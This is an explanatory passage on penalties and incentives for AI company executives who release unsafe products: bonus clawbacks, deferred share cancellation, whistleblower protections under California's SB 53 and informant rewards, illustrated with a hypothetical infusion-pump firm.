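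A clawback makes executives return pay they have already received. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, American regulators can recover some bonuses when misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, even if the chief executive was not personally to blame. If an AI company recovered only the $5 million bonus after every fatal failure, the executive would lose it 10 per cent of the time and still gain $4.5 million on average by releasing on time. The company would have to recover about $50 million to make delay worthwhile.

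Few bonuses are that large, but some AI executives own shares worth much more. A company could hold back some of these shares for several years after each release and cancel them if the product caused serious harm. But executives would then have a strong financial reason to hide the harm, so an outsider would need to decide whether it had occurred.

Staff who report problems make all these penalties more likely to apply. In the worked example, if protecting them raised the chance of conviction after a fatal failure from 5 to 25 per cent, it would have the same effect as making prison five times worse. California's SB 53 already bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. A financial reward could also help, because an employee who reports an employer may never work in the industry again. American financial regulators pay informants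 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in large cases.

The staff of the infusion-pump firm would probably need a wider law than SB 53, one that let the head of safety take the test results to the regulator as soon as the chief executive refused a delay. If the law also copied the Dutch rule, engineers could report a mistake in the dosing software without creating evidence against themselves. Prosecutors could still use that report against a chief executive who had read it and released the agent anyway.
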